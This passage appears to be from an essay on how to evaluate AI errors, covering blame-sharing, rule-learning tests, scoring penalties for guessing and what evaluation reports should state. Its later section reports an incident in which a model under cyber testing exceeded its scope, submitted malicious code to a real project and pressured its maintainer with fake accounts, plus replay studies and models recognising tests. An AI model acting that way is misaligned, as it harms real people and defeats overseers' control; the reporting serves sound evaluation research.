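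AUDITA also discusses the "honest error", in which an agent fulfils all its duties, reasons consistently and still reaches a wrong answer. An agent can therefore make an error without neglecting a duty, and a false answer alone is not enough to determine who is answerable for it.

### Failures without a faulty agent

Some failures involve no individual mistake that could be corrected. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed, so checking the parts separately is not enough. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers classify some harms of this kind as structural risks, separate from misuse, misalignment and mistakes. These harms arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one person or system would not have prevented them.

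The two doctors who abandoned drug B are not an example. Their methods failed together, but both would eventually have found the better drug if one of them had experimented as often as she would have working alone.

Suppose instead that ten companies each run an agent that sends 10 requests a minute to a shared service, a reasonable rate that breaks no rule. The service can handle only 60 requests a minute, so it collapses. Stopping one agent would still leave 90 requests, and the companies would have to stop four to get down to 60. Under the counterfactual test, no agent is to blame, as when the researcher and the coder both erred, but here every agent followed its instructions. The Shapley value gives each agent a tenth of the blame. Chockler and Halpern's measure makes each responsible to degree ¼, because three others would have to stop before stopping that agent would prevent the collapse.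 These numbers measure how much each agent contributed to the overload, but they don't show that any agent made an error.

Whether this failure is structural also depends on whom we include. If the service's owner could have limited the total number of requests in time, that one change would have prevented the collapse, and we would naturally ask whether the owner should have made it. If no one could have imposed a limit, the companies would have had to agree on one.

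## How to evaluate a single learning system

An evaluator who tests one system by itself doesn't have to divide the blame for failures among a team. The evaluator often reports a single error rate, the number of errors divided by the number of attempts. But counting errors requires a standard for right and wrong answers, a reason that standard applies to this system, and a way to tell which performances are the system's own.

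Statistical work on error usually assumes a standard for what counts as an error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, then proves lower bounds on how often certain models produce errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training texts appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The general proof works for any division of outputs into valid ones and errors, so an evaluator can't use it to decide which outputs count as errors.

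The same paper describes a case where it is unclear which standard applies. A user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The question and answer alone don't show whether the model made a mistake, because that depends on what the user meant and whether the model could have known it.

What counts as part of a learning system can matter as much as the standard used to judge it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI systems learn to handle unfamiliar environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model used a special harness, the software that connects a model to its task, and scored only 62.7% with the test's standard one. Both scores can be accurate because each applies to a different combination of model and harness. A company that plans to build its own software around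 the model will probably learn more from the lower score.

### What each position asks of an evaluator

Suppose a system answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. The four main positions differ over what an evaluator has to find out before calling this the system's own error, so they also differ over what to add to an ordinary test. None of them implies that 28 is the correct sum.

| Position | What the evaluator has to find out | What to add to the test |
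|---|---|---|
| Error requires a community | Whether the system takes part in the practice of adding, or only prints text that other people read as sums | Challenge its answers and let it reply |
| One other person is enough | What the system and the examiner are both responding to | Show both of them the same objects, change the objects, and discuss any disagreement |
| A learner can set its own standard | Which answer the system would keep after investigation | Have it check in several ways, without hinting at the answer |
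| Functions set the standard | What training selected the system to do, or what people use it for | Study its training and use, and test cases where the possible functions give different answers |

These additions matter most for repairing the system. If it withdraws the answer 28 as soon as it checks, its developers may only need to make it check more often. If it keeps 28 no matter how it checks, they will have to change the method or the training that produced the answer.

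Someone who only wants to know whether to trust the system with sums can ignore most of this, because the answer 28 will mislead them on any of the four views. Defenders of every view also have reason to check the answer key, since even if a community sets the standard, one examiner's recorded answer may not match it. The system's confidence does not prove that it is right on any of these views.

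### Testing for a rule

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) uses Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus to argue that ordinary tests do not establish that a model has learned a rule. Training and testing together cover only finitely many examples, and many different rules fit all of them. A high score therefore doesn't show which rule, if any, the model will follow in new cases.

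They propose testing two abilities, abstraction and recursion, that they think people use to go beyond examples. Abstraction replaces particular quantities with variables to form a general function. Recursion repeatedly applies a fixed procedure to its own results.

The abstraction test pairs each of 214 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, with a new problem that has the same structure but a different story and different numbers. In one original problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model learns which variable stands for which quantity and must write a formula for her income, here (a − b − c)d. It must then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps back 89 and 53 for different purposes, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is $3,485.

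When the researchers asked only for the answers to the new problems, Qwen3-32B got 91.6% right and the smaller Qwen3-8B got 90.2%, a difference of three problems. When the models had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a difference of 32 problems. An evaluator who looked only at direct answers would have thought the two models almost equally good.

A low score on the formula test can have several causes. When the largest number in each new problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5%. Its formulas were still mostly right, but it gave correct answers to only 90 of the 191 problems for which it had a correct formula. It scored 45.3% when given the same labelled numbers without being asked to use a formula. Much of the difficulty was therefore probably in the long arithmetic, which the model had to do without a calculator and with its extended reasoning switched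 off. Many people who understand multiplication would also fail to multiply such numbers in their heads.

For recursion, Barman and colleagues gave the models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers. At each step, the model adds the last digits and any carry, writes down the new digit, records the new carry and removes the last digit from each number. It repeats this until no digits are left. The researchers asked for a record of every step as well as the sum.

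Qwen3-32B gave the correct sum for 90 of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90 cases. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 at every step, and its recorded steps lead to 100,000, but it still gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all the number lengths tested, its carries were right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry.

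Unlike the forgetful learner, which drops its carries and gets the wrong sum, this model often got the right sum despite writing the wrong carries. Whether it made an error in those cases depends on the task. By the standard of addition it made none, but it had also been told to follow a procedure and failed to do so. That failure would matter a great deal to someone who planned to check the answer by reading the working, though perhaps not to someone who only needs the sum.

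Only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums matched the result of its own recorded working, which suggests that it did not use the steps it recorded. It may still have had another method of adding. The same problem arose in geometry, where the researchers stated a rule and asked yes-or-no questions about it. One model, OLMo-2-32B, answered 57.4% of the questions correctly but gave sound working for only 17.6%. The correct answer to half the questions was "yes", so a model could do nearly as well by guessing.

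All the models in these experiments are open and small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. There is still reason to check the working separately, because a model at any level of ability can reach a correct final answer through a faulty procedure.

### Why a longer test is still finite

The new tests do not refute Kripke's sceptic either. If a model added numbers of up to 50 digits perfectly, the sceptic could still invent a function that differs from addition only for longer numbers. The sceptic could also reinterpret the symbols in a formula just as easily as the plus sign. Barman and colleagues recognise that success on a finite set of new cases is not enough, and this limit applies to their own cases too.

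Barman and colleagues also trained several models on addition and tested them on longer numbers. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94.44% of sums in that range right, but 0.10% when the numbers were one or two digits longer. They present such drops in accuracy as what one would expect from the puzzle about plus and quus.

That seems to be a mistake about the puzzle, since no prediction about behaviour follows from it. The sceptic could raise the same doubt about a model that never failed, and a model that answered 5 to every long sum might be quadding perfectly. The collapse is good evidence that the model had not learned a method that works for longer numbers, but this is an ordinary inference from what it did. Models may fail partly because they have trouble lining up the digits. Giving another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, extra information about the position of each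 digit raised its accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than any in its training from zero to 34.2%.

An evaluator can still rule out particular alternatives to the intended rule. A single problem like 19 + 19 would show whether a learner drops its carries, which a million problems like 12 + 13 would not show because they involve no carrying. The test needs to include cases where the likely alternatives give different answers from the intended rule, and a good evaluator will look for those cases in the mistakes of similar systems.

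### Frozen tests and continuing correction

Kripke answers the sceptic by appealing to a community whose members keep correcting each other. Barman and colleagues point out that a model taking a test has no such community, only a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". A pupil can ask what a question means, and a teacher can ask for the reasoning behind an unexpected answer. A benchmark has only one recorded answer to each question, so it offers no way to clarify the question or explain a different answer.

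This fairly describes most tests while they are running, but people also correct benchmarks. In the physics tests, specialists changed their recorded solutions after comparing them with an AI system's answers. The system that took the test usually doesn't take part in this correction.

Evaluators could let the system take part in its own evaluation by asking for a missing assumption, such as which convention for spin a physics question uses, and by giving reasons when it disputes a mark. This would be most useful to defenders of the community view, because it would show whether the system can respond to criticism of its answers. It would also show individualists which answers the system will withdraw.

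A persuasive system might win appeals it should lose, and systems that had different conversations with their examiners would be hard to compare. A fixed test avoids both problems because every system faces the same questions and the same answer key. A sensible compromise is to run the fixed test first, hear appeals afterwards, and then apply each correction to the answers of every system that took the test. The reviewers should not know which system made each appeal.

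As Barman and colleagues note, even a well-run practice of correction can establish which answers are correct without revealing what ability produced them. A system that agrees with its examiners may be using a method that will fail on new questions, so the examiners still have to test how it reaches its answers.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a system should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A test with this rule would have given each answer zero points, the same as "I don't know".

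Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine of them used right-or-wrong grading as their main measure. They argue that this is one reason why models keep producing confident falsehoods, since developers train them to do well on such tests. They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A system whose chance of being right is p can then expect to score

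p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is greater than zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the paper misprints it as 2.

The instructions should include the threshold, partly because the system can't otherwise tell how cautious to be. The threshold also affects what we can fairly call an error. If an examiner asks for a best guess and then criticises the system for guessing, the examiner has changed the standard after the test. A wrong guess is still false, but guessing was a fault only if the instructions or the system's purpose called for more caution.

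The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately. Its AA-Omniscience test has 6,000 factual questions, and its main index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate". The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains that this is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers, so a model can lower it by declining to answer.

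In late 2025, The Decoder reported rates of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at its high setting and 64% for Grok 4. These figures are about a year old and are weak evidence about the newest models.

A model with a low rate may still answer few questions correctly, and which model is best can depend on the penalty. In the same results, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly and scored 13 on the index, which implies that about 40% of its answers were wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and scored 4.8, which implies about 31% were wrong. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer instead of one, Gemini would have scored about −67 and Claude about −58, reversing their order. This calculation assumes that neither model would have behaved differently if told about the larger penalty. The threshold therefore needs to be in the question as well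 as in the marking, so that a model can take it into account.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 factual questions, attaches a document to some of them, and marks 80 answers right and 20 wrong.

A specialist then checks the 20 rejected answers and finds that the key was wrong about two of them. The model now has 82 right answers and 18 errors. This correction could only have raised the score, because nobody checked the 80 accepted answers.

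Five of the 18 errors come from a false document that the evaluator gave the model. Perhaps the document had the wrong year for a treaty, and the model repeated it. That answer is wrong if the question was when the countries signed the treaty, but right if the question was what date the document gives. If all five questions were of the second kind, the model would have 87 correct answers.

Whether the system failed also depends on where the evaluator draws its boundary. If a search program that is part of the product had chosen the document, the product would have failed even if the model had read the document accurately. The evaluator could also apply the counterfactual test by replacing the false document with a correct one and checking whether the answer changes. Deleting the five questions would hide that the model repeats false documents, which users need to know. It is better to report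 18 false answers and add that five came from a false document.

Now suppose the evaluator sets a threshold of 0.75, so that each wrong answer costs three points. The model's score is

82 − (3 × 18) = 28.

In another run, the model declines to answer 20 of the questions. Six of those answers would have been right and 14 wrong, which the evaluator knows from the earlier run. The model now has 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and its score is

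76 − (3 × 4) = 64.

Other penalties give different results for the same two runs.

| Scoring rule | Answers all 100 questions | Declines 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82 | 76 |
| Threshold 0.5 (penalty 1) | 64 | 72 |
| Threshold 0.75 (penalty 3) | 28 | 64 |
| Threshold 0.9 (penalty 9) | −80 | 40 |

The model had no more knowledge in the second run than in the first. It just stopped giving answers that had a 30% chance of being right, which are worth giving only if the threshold is below 0.3. Its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, would fall from 100% to 4 out of 24, or about 17%. If wrong answers carry no penalty, though, the second run scores lower than the first. That ranking may be right for a quiz, but not for a pharmacist who wants to know a safe dose.

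### Whether a false belief explains the failure

In the invented example, the evaluator knows where the false belief came from. When a model reaches a false belief by itself, the evaluator has more trouble telling whether that belief explains what the model did. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, separate mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" so broadly that it includes cases where training has taught a system to believe that a harmful action is good.

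The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to investigate this question after an incident in July 2026, when it was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

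The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the incident became public, the institute did not yet know how far the model had believed this. If it sincerely believed that nobody real was involved, the attack might have been a mistake about the facts, in which case correcting the belief should have stopped it.

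Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run in a simulated environment. They stopped shortly before the attack and edited the summary the model used to keep track of its work. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model carry on in some replays and asked it about the situation in others.

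After about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every replay they observed, even with all 16 edits. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped most attacks, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Information about who would be harmed had hardly any effect on whether it attacked.

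This is strong evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it lacked the relevant facts. It is weaker evidence about what the model believed while it was acting, because a direct question may prompt a model to consider something it had ignored during the task. In many of the replays in which models attacked, they never mentioned possible harm. Ignoring an obvious question is different from answering it wrongly or knowing the answer and going ahead anyway.

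Järviniemi and colleagues found another reason to doubt that this was an honest mistake. The model often argued badly that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a person who uses AI tools to write code could have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified was meant to support the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which made the attack seem acceptable. Random mistakes would probably not all have supported the same conclusion.

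Most of the other models the researchers compared also attacked in situations where, when asked, they recognised that attacking would do harm. The size of this gap between what they recognised and what they did depended on the question, and only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Anthropic also ran replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

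Replays have their own weakness, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation is now correct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these replays, but it was also more likely to reason that someone might be testing its alignment, so its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

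Sometimes the evaluators cause the false belief. In September 2026, Anthropic described four other incidents that occurred while Claude was working on cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. An evaluation that left out these instructions would make the incidents look more like the July incident than they were.

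### What an evaluation report should state

- What counted as a right answer, where that standard came from, and what could show that it was mistaken. This includes how many recorded answers someone checked, and whether they checked accepted answers as well as rejected ones.
- Why the standard applies to this system: its instructions, what its developers trained it to do, and what people will use it for.
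- Where the boundary lies. The report should name the exact version of the model, its settings, tools and harness, and any help from people or other systems.
- The numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, the penalty for a wrong answer, and whether the system knew the penalty in advance.
- Which alternatives to the intended rule the test could detect, and whether the evaluators checked the working or only the final answers.
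- Which answers the system kept when it checked them again, and exactly how the evaluators asked it to do so.
- For each serious failure, what the system had seen and what the evaluators had told it, and whether it behaved differently in a replay with correct information.
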